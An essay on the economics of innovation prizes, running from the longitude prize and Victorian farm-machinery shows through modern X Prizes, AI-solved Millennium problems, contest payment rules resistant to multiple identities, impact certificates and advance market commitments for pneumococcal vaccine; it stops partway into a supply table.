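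In 1761 Harrison's son took a much smaller timekeeper, a large watch, to Jamaica, and after 81 days it was only about five seconds out. The Board of Longitude, which ran the prize, suspected this was luck and asked for a second trial, which the watch passed in 1764. Parliament then split the reward in two. Harrison could have the first £10,000 for revealing how the watch worked, but to get the rest he had to show that other people could make watches as good as his. The Board never declared a winner, but after Harrison appealed to the king, Parliament paid him a further £8,750 in 1773, when he was 80.

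*Law and Longitude*, an article in the Tulane Law Review, considers how a court might have ruled and finds that the Board interpreted the statute reasonably, contrary to the popular story that it cheated Harrison. The 1714 act asked for a method that was "practicable and useful at sea", and a single, extremely expensive watch did not prove that ordinary ships could carry one. Khan is more critical of the Board, because some of the people Harrison had to deal with were trying to win the prize themselves. Khan also argues that withholding a prize from someone who has met the conditions gives other inventors less reason to try for the next one.

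The prize was expensive to run. The Board spent £157,000 over its lifetime, including £53,000 on awards and almost as much on salaries and other expenses.

The Longitude Act did not stop anyone from patenting, and Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, found that the inventors of marine clocks patented frequently, though economists often cite longitude as an example of a prize that worked where a patent would not have. They argue that the prize brought important inventors into the field, the Board of Longitude's progress payments helped them afford the research, and patents led them to disclose their designs. An earlier version of the study, published by Nicholas (2015) under the same title, found that the timing of the progress payments had no systematic effect on when inventors entered or patented, which is a reason for caution about the payments'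 role. Patenting increased after the Board had closed, as inventors refined the clocks.

### Ploughs, reapers and gold medals

Researchers can't tell how much difference the longitude prize made, because they can't observe the eighteenth century without it. To learn what effect prizes have, they need to study many of them, and the best collection is of prizes for farm machinery.

The Royal Agricultural Society of England began holding annual shows in 1839. It published a list of prizes a year before each show, with the types of machine it wanted and the cash or medal offered for each. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, collected 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from a century of these shows and matched them with British patents.

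The society tested reapers on working farms at harvest time, and its engineer invented an instrument to measure how hard a horse had to pull each plough. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a machine that could bind cut grain into sheaves, because none of the entries worked well enough. The American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick won it the following year with an improved model. The society more or less wanted its prizes to stimulate competition, and in 1855 established manufacturers complained that they were "an undue stimulus to competition".

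The cash was modest, at about a third of the price of a single machine. Doubling the total cash on offer for a type of machine brought in about 7% more entrants. Each extra silver medal brought in 9% more and each extra gold medal 53% more. The gold medal estimate falls to about 22% after accounting for cash offered alongside the medal, and could then be due to chance. Doubling the number of cash prizes raised entry by 23%, while making each prize larger reduced it slightly. Brunt and colleagues think inventors mainly wanted the society's approval, which they could advertise to buyers.

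More entrants would not necessarily mean more inventions, because people might bring machines they already had. Brunt and colleagues therefore also counted patents, and found no detectable effect of prizes on patenting over the whole century. But the society could choose where to offer prizes. If it favoured fields where inventors were already busy or stuck, a simple comparison would be misleading.

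From 1856 to 1872 it gave up most of that choice by rotating the prizes through three groups of machines on a fixed three-year cycle, so their timing did not depend on recent progress. In those years, an extra gold medal raised the number of patents for the relevant machines by 12% to 16%, whereas doubling the cash raised it by less than 1%. Brunt and colleagues also looked at patents whose owners later paid a £50 fee to keep them in force, a sign that they were valuable. An extra gold medal raised the number of these by 23%, though this estimate also weakens when the analysis accounts for cash.

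Prizes might have led inventors to switch from one type of machine to another instead of inventing more. The 2011 paper found no sign of this. The published version, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), is more cautious and attributes part of the increase to switching. Some inventors may also have held back a finished machine until its type was next eligible for a prize.

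The society offered only 16 gold medals in the century, so the most striking estimates rest on very few cases. Even so, this is the strongest evidence available. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, found no other study that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on patents. Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that promotes such prizes, still describes the evidence on their causal impact as "emerging".

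Careful judging was also expensive. By 1878 the society was spending about £2,000 a year on trials, and the cost was a major reason it later held fewer competitions.

### Judges at the industrial fairs

Other exhibitions gave medals to whatever impressed the judges. Nobody had announced a target, so these were not inducement prizes, but the recognition could still affect later patenting. After the Crystal Palace exhibition in London in 1851, US patenting in the prize-winning technologies rose by 40% compared with the other exhibits. A comparison with technologies that appeared on the front page of *Scientific American* suggests that publicity was an important reason. Other inventors may have learned from the medals which fields were promising.

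That is only useful if the judges can recognise a good invention. Khan (2014), in *Inventing in the Shadow of the Patent System*, doubts that they could. Khan sampled about 5,150 exhibits from 12 fairs that the Massachusetts Charitable Mechanic Association held in Boston between 1837 and 1874. The sample included every medal winner and a random selection of exhibits that received a diploma, the lowest award.

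The judges do not seem to have been rewarding inventiveness, since medals were about as common in fast-moving fields as in others. In the sample, 37% of exhibits in heating, power and electrical goods won gold or silver, compared with 35% in clothing. Neither machinists nor inventions that had found a commercial buyer did better than the rest. Women were less likely than men to win gold or silver, and wealthier people were more likely to. Exhibitors were a privileged group to begin with. They owned real estate worth $7,926 on average in 1860, compared with $4,158 for patent holders in general.

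Some decisions look odd. Isaac Lamb's knitting machine won silver at the 1867 World's Fair in Paris but only bronze in Boston two years later. Judges gave one steam engine a diploma even though they wrote that they knew of "no distinctive feature" worth mentioning. In 1874 the organisers complained that some panels were strict while others were swayed by "sympathy or good-fellowship", and said they would leave their successors to decide whether prizes were wise.

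The statistics are weaker evidence against the prizes than the anecdotes are. Everyone in Khan's sample won something, so the study can only compare higher awards with lower ones. Its variables explain very little about who won the top medals, but none of them directly measures how good an invention was. The results would look much the same if judges had rewarded quality that the census did not record. The link between wealth and awards is also small, and Khan accepts that better entrepreneurs may simply have been richer.

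### Why the historical studies disagree

In *Inventing Prizes*, Khan extends the case against prizes from Boston to Britain and France. Fewer than 40% of Britain's great inventors before the First World War received any award. An elite education doubled their chances, while scientific or technical training made no significant difference. In France, the Society for the Encouragement of National Industry had offered 184,000 francs in prizes by 1820 but had paid out only 41.6% of that. A French prize of 100,000 francs for a cholera cure attracted many useless entries and remained largely unclaimed well into the twentieth century.

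Khan is right that a fair assessment has to include prizes like these, which rarely appear in celebratory histories. But an unclaimed prize costs the sponsor less than a research grant that produces nothing, because the sponsor keeps the money, although it could have used it for something else in the meantime.

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers asked different questions. Brunt and colleagues asked whether advertising a prize for a type of machine led people to invent more machines of that type. Khan asked whether judges picked the best inventions and whether prizes worked as well as patents. A poorly judged prize can still attract many inventors, at least until they lose faith in it.

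The prizes were also very different. The agricultural society named its targets in advance and measured how well each machine worked in a field. The Massachusetts judges had to assess anything from bonnet trimmings to steam engines, and each panel set its own standard. Khan's strongest complaints are about judgement, so they have less force when a sponsor can replace judgement with a test. They remain serious for inventions whose value is a matter of opinion.

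Khan also objects that exhibitions distort the picture of invention, because the host country always dominates. Britain and its colonies supplied 53% of the exhibitors in London in 1851 but only 15% in Paris four years later. This would undermine comparisons between countries, but it matters less for comparisons between winners and losers at the same exhibition, such as the one that found a 40% increase after the Crystal Palace.

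The two sides largely agree about medals. Khan found that manufacturers who could choose between a medal and its cash value usually took the medal, then advertised it on their packaging. Khan sees this as evidence that prizes served marketing more than invention, while Brunt and colleagues see the marketing as the incentive.

The studies differ more sharply on whether prizes spread knowledge. Brunt and colleagues point out that the agricultural shows let almost nine million visitors look at new machines. But Khan mapped inventions at US fairs across several cities and found that patents led to more inventions in nearby counties, while prizes did not. This may be because a patent has to describe how an invention works, while a visitor to a fair might see only the outside.

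### Spacecraft and driverless cars

Modern sponsors have mostly preferred measurable targets. Brunt and colleagues report that 26 teams spent more than $100 million in total competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight. The aerospace designer Burt Rutan and the billionaire Paul Allen led the winning team.

That is an average of almost $4 million per team. If the teams had been equally likely to win, each team's chance would have been worth less than $400,000. Most of them must have wanted something else as well, such as fame or a future business in space tourism.

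Society pays for all 26 attempts, including the ones that duplicated each other, so this may look like a bargain only to the sponsor. Some teams might also have spent the money without a prize. Kudymowa and colleagues found claims that prizes attract between 2 and 50 times their value in private spending. Their own best guess for large prizes is 2 to 10 times, but they had not checked the underlying figures.

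DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million in 2004 for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 230 kilometres of the Mojave Desert. The best entry managed 12 kilometres, and no one won the prize. DARPA doubled the prize and held another race in October 2005, over 212 kilometres. Five vehicles finished, and a team from Stanford University won in just under seven hours. Sebastian Thrun, who led the team, later started Google's driverless-car project.

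This was remarkable progress in 18 months, and a clear target with a public deadline probably helped. But universities had been working on driverless vehicles for decades, partly with DARPA's own grants. The prize may have worked so well because the people who could win it had trained on earlier research grants.

The Progressive Automotive X Prize offered $10 million for cars that could travel 100 miles on a gallon of fuel or the equivalent amount of energy. In 2010 a team called Edison2 won $5 million for a very light four-seat car, and Li-ion Motors and X-Tracer won $2.5 million each for electric vehicles. All three met the target, but none of their cars reached the mass market.

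Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012), in *Grand Innovation Prizes*, followed this contest closely and compared it with what economists and policymakers say about prizes. They found that the specifications were much harder to write than theory suggests. For example, a target in miles per gallon can't be applied to an electric car until somebody decides how much electricity counts as a gallon of petrol. They also found that theorists had misunderstood the role of patents, which remained part of the incentive, and had largely overlooked the work of governing a contest. *Governing Innovation Prizes* (2014), a summary of another case study of the same prize, also focuses on problems of governance.

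A sponsor can protect itself against a winning product that few people buy by tying the prize money to sales. In 1992 a group of US electricity companies offered $30 million for a more efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool's design won the following year, but most of the money depended on selling at least 250,000 of the refrigerators by 1997. According to Williams, sales fell short, perhaps because the refrigerator was too expensive, and Whirlpool never received the prize.

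### One winner or several?

A sponsor also has to decide how to divide the money. Graff Zivin and a co-author tested this in an innovation contest at a large life sciences company. The total prize money was the same in both versions of the contest, but in one the best entry won all of it and in the other the ten best entries shared it. The single prize led to more novel ideas. It did not reduce people's average output, and it increased output among people working in teams.

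This makes sense if a contestant can choose how much risk to take. A safe and fairly good idea is often enough when the ten best entries all win something, but a long shot becomes more attractive when only the best one wins. However, people chose whether to work alone or in a team, so the larger effect on teams may partly reflect who joined them. They were also competing within a company, whereas some entrants in the Ansari contest risked their own savings for years.

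Kudymowa and colleagues conclude that no prize structure is clearly best. A single large prize may work better in a one-off contest, and several prizes over a series of contests, where losers need a reason to enter again.

The number of entrants involves a similar trade-off. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of finding a solution. With 10 entrants, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%, and with 50 it is 92%. But if only one of them can be paid, each of the 50 has less than a 2% chance of winning the money and may not try very hard. Kudymowa and colleagues find evidence that smaller contests get more effort from each person, while larger ones are more likely to produce an exceptional solution.

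### Who could use the winning inventions?

Very few of these prizes released the winning invention to everyone. The longitude prize came closest, because the Board made Harrison explain his watch and then published the design.

| Prize | Winners | Who could use the result |
|---|---|---|
| Longitude, 1714 | John Harrison received most of the money, but the Board never declared a winner | Anyone skilled enough could copy Harrison's published design; other inventors patented their own |
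| Royal Agricultural Society, 1839–1939 | Almost all British, apart from a few foreigners such as McCormick | Anyone could inspect the machines, but 22% of the winning inventions had patents |
| Crystal Palace, 1851 | Exhibitors from many countries | A special law let exhibitors show an invention first and patent it afterwards |
| Massachusetts fairs, 1837–1874 | Mostly local people and companies, wealthier than typical patent holders | At least 16% of the exhibits in Khan's sample had patents |
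| Ansari X Prize, 2004 | Burt Rutan and Paul Allen | The winners kept the technology and licensed it to Virgin Galactic |
| DARPA Grand Challenge, 2005 | Stanford University | The team kept its rights but published a detailed account of its methods |
| Automotive X Prize, 2010 | Edison2, Li-ion Motors and X-Tracer | The teams kept their designs |

Letting winners keep their patents has some advantages. The French inventor Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès won a prize from Napoleon III for a cheap substitute for butter, and also patented his margarine in several countries. The buyers of his Dutch and American patents improved it into a marketable product. Khan doubts that Mège-Mouriès would have done this work himself. Sponsors also save money, because a winner who can still profit from a patent will accept a smaller prize.

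However, the public may pay twice, once for the prize and again through a higher price for the product. Brunt and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the agricultural society, whose medals helped to sell patented machines and so may have increased the deadweight loss from the patents.

One sponsor, the Royal Society of Arts in London, which began offering prizes in 1754, did insist on open access by not allowing winners to patent their inventions. Khan argues that this drove away the inventors it most wanted to attract, because those with valuable inventions patented them instead. People with minor inventions tried for prizes, which might be worth more than the inventions themselves. When Samuel Clegg patented an important gas meter in 1815, the society could not reward it and instead gave its gold medal to a small improvement on his design.

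The society's choice of subjects did not help. Between 1754 and 1782, it gave 32.5% of its money to the "polite arts", such as drawing and sculpture, and only 7.3% to manufacturing. The more basic problem was that it asked inventors to give up patents for prizes worth less than the patents. By the 1820s the society had largely stopped relying on prizes and was lobbying for patents instead.

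## What happens to prizes when AI systems can win them?

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved two mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. By early December the sponsor had paid nobody. OpenAI, which solved one of them, did not want the money, and the sponsor was still discussing how its rules applied. Nobody can patent a theorem, so a prize was the obvious way to pay for these results. The two cases suggest that prizes can still steer AI developers towards particular problems, but that sponsors need to rethink how much they pay and to whom.

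### The Navier–Stokes problem

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, set aside $7 million for solutions to seven Millennium Prize Problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians did not know whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that others had solved two of the Millennium problems, then set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. After about 100 AI agents solved a related problem in 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after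 the effort began. Another model spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that all the text the agents produced, on every problem they tried, would have cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 43% of that total, or $6.5 million. An Estonian radio commentary in Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) gives a higher estimate of at least $10 million. Only OpenAI knows the true figure, and none of these estimates seems to include the cost of building the model.

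OpenAI announced it did not intend to claim the prize, but still faced a dispute over credit. Twelve hours before its announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had released related results with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had heard about their approach and raced ahead with it, and whether their private work in OpenAI's coding tool had played a part, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

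OpenAI accepts that the rumours behind its effort were about this pair, but denies that its researchers or agents saw their work before its release. It says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it "cannot rule out" the possibility. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's proof followed a similar method to theirs. The similarity doesn't settle whether OpenAI used the pair's work, because both teams relied heavily on earlier published work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

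### The Riemann hypothesis and the Clay Institute's rules

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it in about six weeks of collaboration with an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's AI system. The proof is around 17 million lines of Lean (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, welcomed the result but thought it a slight pity that no human yet fully understood the proof, according to 부산일보's *AI가 푼 리만 가설, 상금 13억 원 누가 받나* (2026).

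The prize also depends on human understanding. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board approved in 2018, a solution must normally appear in a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must come to accept the solution. The institute may judge acceptance by the articles and conferences that discuss the proof and the awards that recognise it. A committee of at least three people, including two experts in the field, then examines the solution. Even if a journal published the Riemann proof before the end of 2026, the institute could not pay until late 2028 unless it changed its rules.

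A computer check does not replace these steps. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute accepted that Alpöge's proof had passed formal verification, but expected an "arduous" journey from there to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". The institute conceded that it had written its rules when computer checking was much less developed, but said that their principles, which concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", remain valid.

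The 2018 rules require general acceptance but do not mention understanding, so the institute is interpreting them. Its interpretation fits the purpose of the prizes, which it set up partly to deepen human understanding of mathematics. A proof that nobody can follow gives other mathematicians a true statement but few new ideas to use elsewhere.

The condition may also leave the people who spend years explaining the proof without the $1 million. A sponsor could instead pay part of the money when a computer confirms the proof and give the rest to whoever makes it understandable. Parliament split the longitude reward in a similar way.

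### Did the money matter?

The cash can hardly have been OpenAI's motive, since the company spent several times the value of the prize and did not want the money. Its stated goal was to report on the progress of its models. Sam Altman also admitted that OpenAI had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was "curious if ours could do it too". Some Victorian manufacturers similarly preferred a medal to its cash value.

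The prize may still have influenced what OpenAI worked on. When the company wanted to test its new model, it turned to a list that the Clay Institute had drawn up 26 years earlier. We can't tell whether the list would have been as attractive without a $1 million prize for each problem, since the Riemann hypothesis, at least, was famous long before 2000.

The prospect of fame gives companies no reason to attempt an obscure problem, even a useful one. Suppose an attempt costs $6.5 million and has a one-in-three chance of success. A company that cares only about the money would need a prize of at least $19.5 million, or $1.95 million if computing became ten times cheaper. Sponsors of less famous problems therefore can't conclude from Navier–Stokes that AI developers will work for almost nothing.

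Competing for fame can also make the work worse. Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned a more elegant account of their results, but felt they had to publish sooner after word reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers "can only be described as AI slop". The Clay Institute's slow process gives mathematicians more reason to write clearly than a race to be first does.

### Who should receive the prize?

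Martin Bridson, the Clay Institute's president, told the BBC that the institute's rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that it had not decided what to do about the Riemann prize (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). The rules make "any person" eligible, apart from people with certain ties to the institute, but do not specify how much of the work that person has to do. Alpöge says he supplied the initial strategy, so an award to him would fit fairly easily within the rules.

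The Navier–Stokes prize is a harder case because the paper's author is OpenAI. Lawyers often treat a company as a person, but the Clay rules allow a prize to be divided among several solvers "or their heirs", which suggests that the institute had human beings in mind. OpenAI has decided not to claim the money, but that does not fully settle the question, because the institute accepts no submissions and chooses winners itself. A solver who does not want the prize can only decline it or avoid publishing in a journal.

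This uncertainty is easier to resolve than the one over inventors in patent law, because the Clay Institute can change or interpret its own rules. A new prize could avoid the question by paying whoever operates the winning system.

Rewarding the people whose ideas the AI system used is harder. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one in which the fluid's speed becomes infinite. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but only with an outside force that was not smooth. The prize problem required a smooth force, and AI supplied that remaining step. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026)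 also stressed that the solution did not come "out of a vacuum".

If a solution depends crucially on insights that someone published earlier, the Clay rules allow the institute to mention those insights in the citation or include their author in the award. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) imagined the whole prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa because an AI system cannot receive it.

That would be an attractive outcome, but it isn't guaranteed. The institute alone decides, and if it can't settle who deserves credit, the rules allow it to pay nobody. Grigori Perelman, who solved the Poincaré conjecture, turned down its $1 million prize partly because the institute had not included Richard Hamilton, whose earlier work Perelman considered essential.

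The rule also covers only published insights, so it does not protect a researcher whose unfinished idea leaks to a rival. An AI developer can be both that rival and the supplier of the researcher's tools. Mathematicians who worry about this may keep promising ideas to themselves or avoid the best AI systems, and either choice would slow research. Axios notes that OpenAI does not by default train its models on data from business customers and lets users of personal accounts opt out. Those safeguards limit one way ideas can leak, but ideas can also spread through rumours.

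### The advantage of owning the computers

Both winning teams had access to AI models that outsiders could not use at any price. The European Mathematical Society called this "worrisome" in OpenAI's case and "a major problem" for equal opportunity in science. Sponsors usually like prizes because anyone might win, but this advantage is small if only a few companies can make a serious attempt.

Buckmaster and Alpöge's work is partial evidence against this worry. They used models from several developers, including OpenAI, and had a computer-checked proof about the Euler equations by 22 August, before OpenAI began its own effort. But Alpöge works at Anthropic, so this was not a team of ordinary outsiders.

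Smaller problems seem open to more people. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, studied a public contest to speed up a defence against attacks by quantum computers. On one of its two tracks, 27 solvers made 44 successive improvements to the best entry. When a problem can be solved in small steps, many people can contribute, but the sponsor then has to divide the money among them.

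### Paying for improvements when anyone can use two names

Zanolini and Le call this kind of contest an open frontier challenge. Any person or AI agent can submit an entry under any name. If the entry beats the current best score, the sponsor accepts and publishes it immediately, and everyone then builds on it. Creating a new identity is free, so one person or company can pose as several entrants. Nobody judges who had the important ideas.

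In their example, Carol raises the best score from 0 to 4, then Alice raises it to 9 and later to 14. The table shows what Carol and Alice earn under four payment rules if no one cheats, and how someone could cheat.

| Payment rule | Honest result | What a cheat could do | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to the final leader | Alice gets $1,000 | Copy Alice's entry and add 0.01 | The copier gets $1,000 and Alice gets nothing |
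| $600 for the largest total gain, $400 for the next | Alice gets $600, Carol $400 | Alice enters her two steps under different names | Alice gets $1,000 and Carol gets nothing |
| $100 per point plus $50 per step | Alice gets $1,100, Carol $450 | Alice cuts one step into two | Alice gets $1,150 |
| $100 per point | Alice gets $1,000, Carol $400 | Any of the above | Alice and Carol get the same as before; a copier gets $1 |

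The last rule works because only the improvement affects the pay. If Φ(x) is the total amount the sponsor has promised for raising the score to x, a step from a to b earns

Φ(b) − Φ(a).

A solver who scores 6 on the way from 4 to 9 earns Φ(6) − Φ(4) and then Φ(9) − Φ(6), which adds up to Φ(9) − Φ(4), the same as for going from 4 to 9 in one step. Zanolini and Le prove that, among rules that depend only on where each step starts and ends, only rules of this form prevent solvers from gaining by splitting or merging steps. The sponsor can pay more for later points than earlier ones, as long as it fixes the prices in advance. It also needs to cap Φ, or it might owe more than it has.

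Ranked prizes are vulnerable to entries under multiple names outside the example too. Zanolini and Le applied the quantum contest's published prize schedule to the same track's record. In one period, the leading solver could have used two names to take both first and second prize, earning $9,600 instead of $6,000. They do not suggest that anybody did this. But an AI developer running thousands of agents could easily give each one its own account.

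The simple rule assumes that scores are exact, as they are when a computer checks a mathematical proof. But many scores vary by chance. In one of Zanolini and Le's tests, a change that only renamed a variable in a training program passed a single-run check 8 times out of 20. Anyone can exploit this by submitting useless changes until one passes by chance. A sponsor that never takes money back cannot fully prevent this without also refusing to pay for real improvements, because a useless entry can, by chance, get any score that a good one can.

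Zanolini and Le therefore propose charging a fee for every submission and basing payment on fresh runs rather than the ones that got the entry accepted. In their simulation, a cheat who submitted 100 copies of the current best entry made an average of $6,172 without a fee and about nothing with a fee of $62 per copy. The fee also cost honest entrants about $124 each, out of average earnings of $1,005. It has to match how much scores vary by chance, which entrants can influence. Useless entries whose scores varied twice as much still made $10,036.

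Paying only for points also fails to reward the owner of an idea for what it adds to later improvements. Suppose one idea adds 1 point by itself and raises the value of three later improvements from 1 point each to 4. Nine of the 12 later points depend on the idea, but at $100 per point its owner receives only $100.

The sponsor might ask solvers to name whoever they built on, but it can't tell honest credit to a stranger from fake credit to the solver's own second account. If it pays a bonus to whoever is named, cheats will name their second accounts. If it takes that bonus from the solver giving credit, honest solvers will lose money. Penalties for lying help only if the sponsor can detect the lies.

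Zanolini and Le also consider paying the owner of an earlier idea a share based on how far the score falls when that idea is removed. They tried this with 24 pairs of contributions to a contest for computer-checked proofs, and none of the later proofs could be completed without the earlier solver's part. For work like that of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, someone still has to judge how much the first contribution was worth.

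### Paying after a discovery proves useful

Retroactive funding pays for work after people can see how useful it was. Unlike an inducement prize, it does not need a target, so it could reward an unforeseen discovery like the seawater filter. But researchers have to do the work first and trust that a funder will reward it.

Impact certificates are meant to bring some of that money forward. A certificate is a tradable claim to whatever a funder eventually pays for a piece of work. Suppose a mathematician needs $50,000, and an investor estimates a one-in-four chance that a foundation will later pay $300,000 for the result. The certificate has an expected value of $75,000, so the investor might buy it for $50,000. The mathematician can start work immediately, and the investor bears the risk.

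This depends on the foundation keeping its promise and judging well. It also gives investors a reason to take risks with other people's safety. An investor can lose no more than $50,000 even if the project does millions of dollars of harm, while a lucky success pays $300,000. The foundation would therefore have to judge whether a project was a good bet when it began, not only whether it turned out well.

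AI also makes mass submission a danger. Suppose a foundation pays $100,000 for each result its reviewers consider useful. Each review costs $2,000, and reviewers approve 1% of worthless results. The table shows what worthless submissions would cost the foundation.

| Worthless submissions | Cost of reviews | Expected wrong payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
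| 10,000 | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million |

A person would struggle to write 10,000 plausible papers, but an AI system might not. The foundation could charge a submission fee, the same remedy as for an open challenge. A worthless submission earns $1,000 on average, so a fee of that size removes the profit, and a fee of $2,000 also covers the cost of the review. A researcher with an 80% chance of approval would still gladly apply, if they had $2,000 to spare. The foundation could refund the fee to successful applicants, but unsuccessful ones would lose it.

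Cheap screening would reduce the need for fees. Tomašev and colleagues expect that methods for ranking ideas before expensive tests will become highly valuable. For mathematics, a funder could require a computer-checked proof, which would eliminate false theorems at little cost. The funder would still have to find the important theorems among thousands that are true but trivial.

### New prizes from the US government

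US policymakers want to use prizes to direct AI towards public goals. Senator Cory Booker introduced the AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026 on 9 February. The bill would have the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, run prizes of at least $1 million in areas such as health, security and the environment. At least one prize would be for using AI against cancer and would award each winner at least $10 million. The NSF would publish clear problem statements and measures of success, and the White House science office would coordinate the release of useful datasets.

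As of May 2026, the bill-tracking site congress.wiki listed no progress since the day Booker introduced the bill. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. According to the site's analysis, well-funded companies may have an advantage in competing for the large prizes. Public datasets would help smaller teams but would not provide the computing power.

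President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to use federal datasets for AI-driven research. The order calls for agencies to "launch coordinated funding opportunities or prize competitions", as far as the law and their budgets allow. An agency could comply by offering ordinary grants instead of prizes.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined earlier federal competitions for lessons the mission could use. It counted 607 between 2020 and 2025, of which 44 involved AI or data for health and biotechnology. Those 44 offered $24.6 million in total, an average of about $560,000, though some offered no money. CSET found that publicity, co-authorship and access to federal research facilities also attracted good entrants, including large companies. Outsiders trying to compete with AI developers might benefit more from computing time than from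 a larger cash prize.

CSET describes federal competitions as generally open to the public, but the main federal law on prizes, section 24 of the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act, generally limits cash prizes to US citizens, permanent residents and companies based mainly in the United States. A US AI developer could therefore win as a company, without having to show that an employee conceived the solution.

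The same law bars the government from acquiring rights in an entrant's invention without written consent. So by default, a developer could win a $10 million cancer prize and keep exclusive rights to the treatment, as long as it had a valid patent or could keep the method secret. An agency that wanted everyone to benefit would have to include an open licence condition in the contest's terms and get entrants to agree to it.

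## Did advance market commitments widen access?

The first advance market commitment (AMC) paid for a vaccine against pneumonia and probably brought it to millions of children in poor countries sooner. It provides much less evidence about whether an AMC can bring about a new discovery, because the vaccine was almost finished when the sponsors launched the scheme. An AMC makes a low price part of the deal, whereas US prize law by default lets a winner keep a treatment expensive.

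### How an AMC works

Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in 2004 for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, which mostly affect people too poor to attract drug companies. The sponsor publishes a standard the product must meet and sets up a fund. Each time an eligible country buys a unit, the fund adds a fixed top-up to the small price the country pays. Once the money runs out, the company has to keep selling at a capped price.

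In the running example, the sponsor would pay the company a $20 top-up per user, as long as the company charged users no more than the $20 supply cost. With 80 million users, the top-ups would total $1.6 billion, as much as the company would have earned from a patent. If the sponsor has misjudged demand and only 40 million people want the drug, the company earns $0.8 billion and doesn't recover its $1.0 billion development cost. The company therefore bears the risk of low demand.

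The promise has to come before the research because a company has little bargaining power once it has spent its money. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, call this a hold-up problem. Suppose an aid agency negotiates on behalf of all 80 million users, who would gain $3.2 billion from getting the drug at cost. If the agency leaves the company only a quarter of that, or $0.8 billion, the company will accept because it has already spent the $1.0 billion on research. A company that expects this won't start the research, since the deal wouldn't cover what it spent.

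Even with a top-up, companies may build too few factories. Suppose only one company supplies the product and draws on the $1.6 billion fund. Leaving interest aside, it would collect the whole fund in eight years with a factory that can serve 10 million people a year, and in four years with one twice as large. If the unspent money earns interest inside the fund, the company eventually collects more with the smaller factory, and the two streams of payments are worth the same today. It then has no reason to build the larger factory, even though doing so would reach everyone years sooner. If the donors keep the interest instead, and the rate is 5%, the payments are worth about $1.45 billion today with the larger factory and $1.32 billion with the smaller one. The extra $130 million gives the company some reason to build the larger factory, but it may not cover the cost of the added capacity.

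Kremer and colleagues show that it works better to tie each company's share of the fund to the amount it commits to supply, as the sponsors of the pneumonia vaccine did.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

The bacterium pneumococcus is the leading cause of severe pneumonia. In 2007, it was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. That year, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for an AMC. Gavi, an international organisation that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, launched the AMC in 2009. The World Bank guaranteed the donors' long-term pledges, which gave companies more reason to trust those pledges.

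The contracts capped the price at $3.50 a dose for ten years, or $10.50 for the three doses a child needs. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, explain that the sponsors expected eligible countries to need 200 million doses a year and divided the fund according to how much of that total each company committed to supply. A company that committed to 30 million doses a year, or 15%, secured 15% of the fund, which is $225 million. It received this as an extra $3.50 on each dose until its share ran out, after about 64 million of the 300 million doses in its contract. It therefore earned $7.00 a dose at first and $3.50 later, an average of $4.25.

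The table shows the supply agreements, using data mainly from Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* for 2019. Prices are as of signing and exclude the top-up.

| Year | Supplier | Doses promised per year | Price per dose | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
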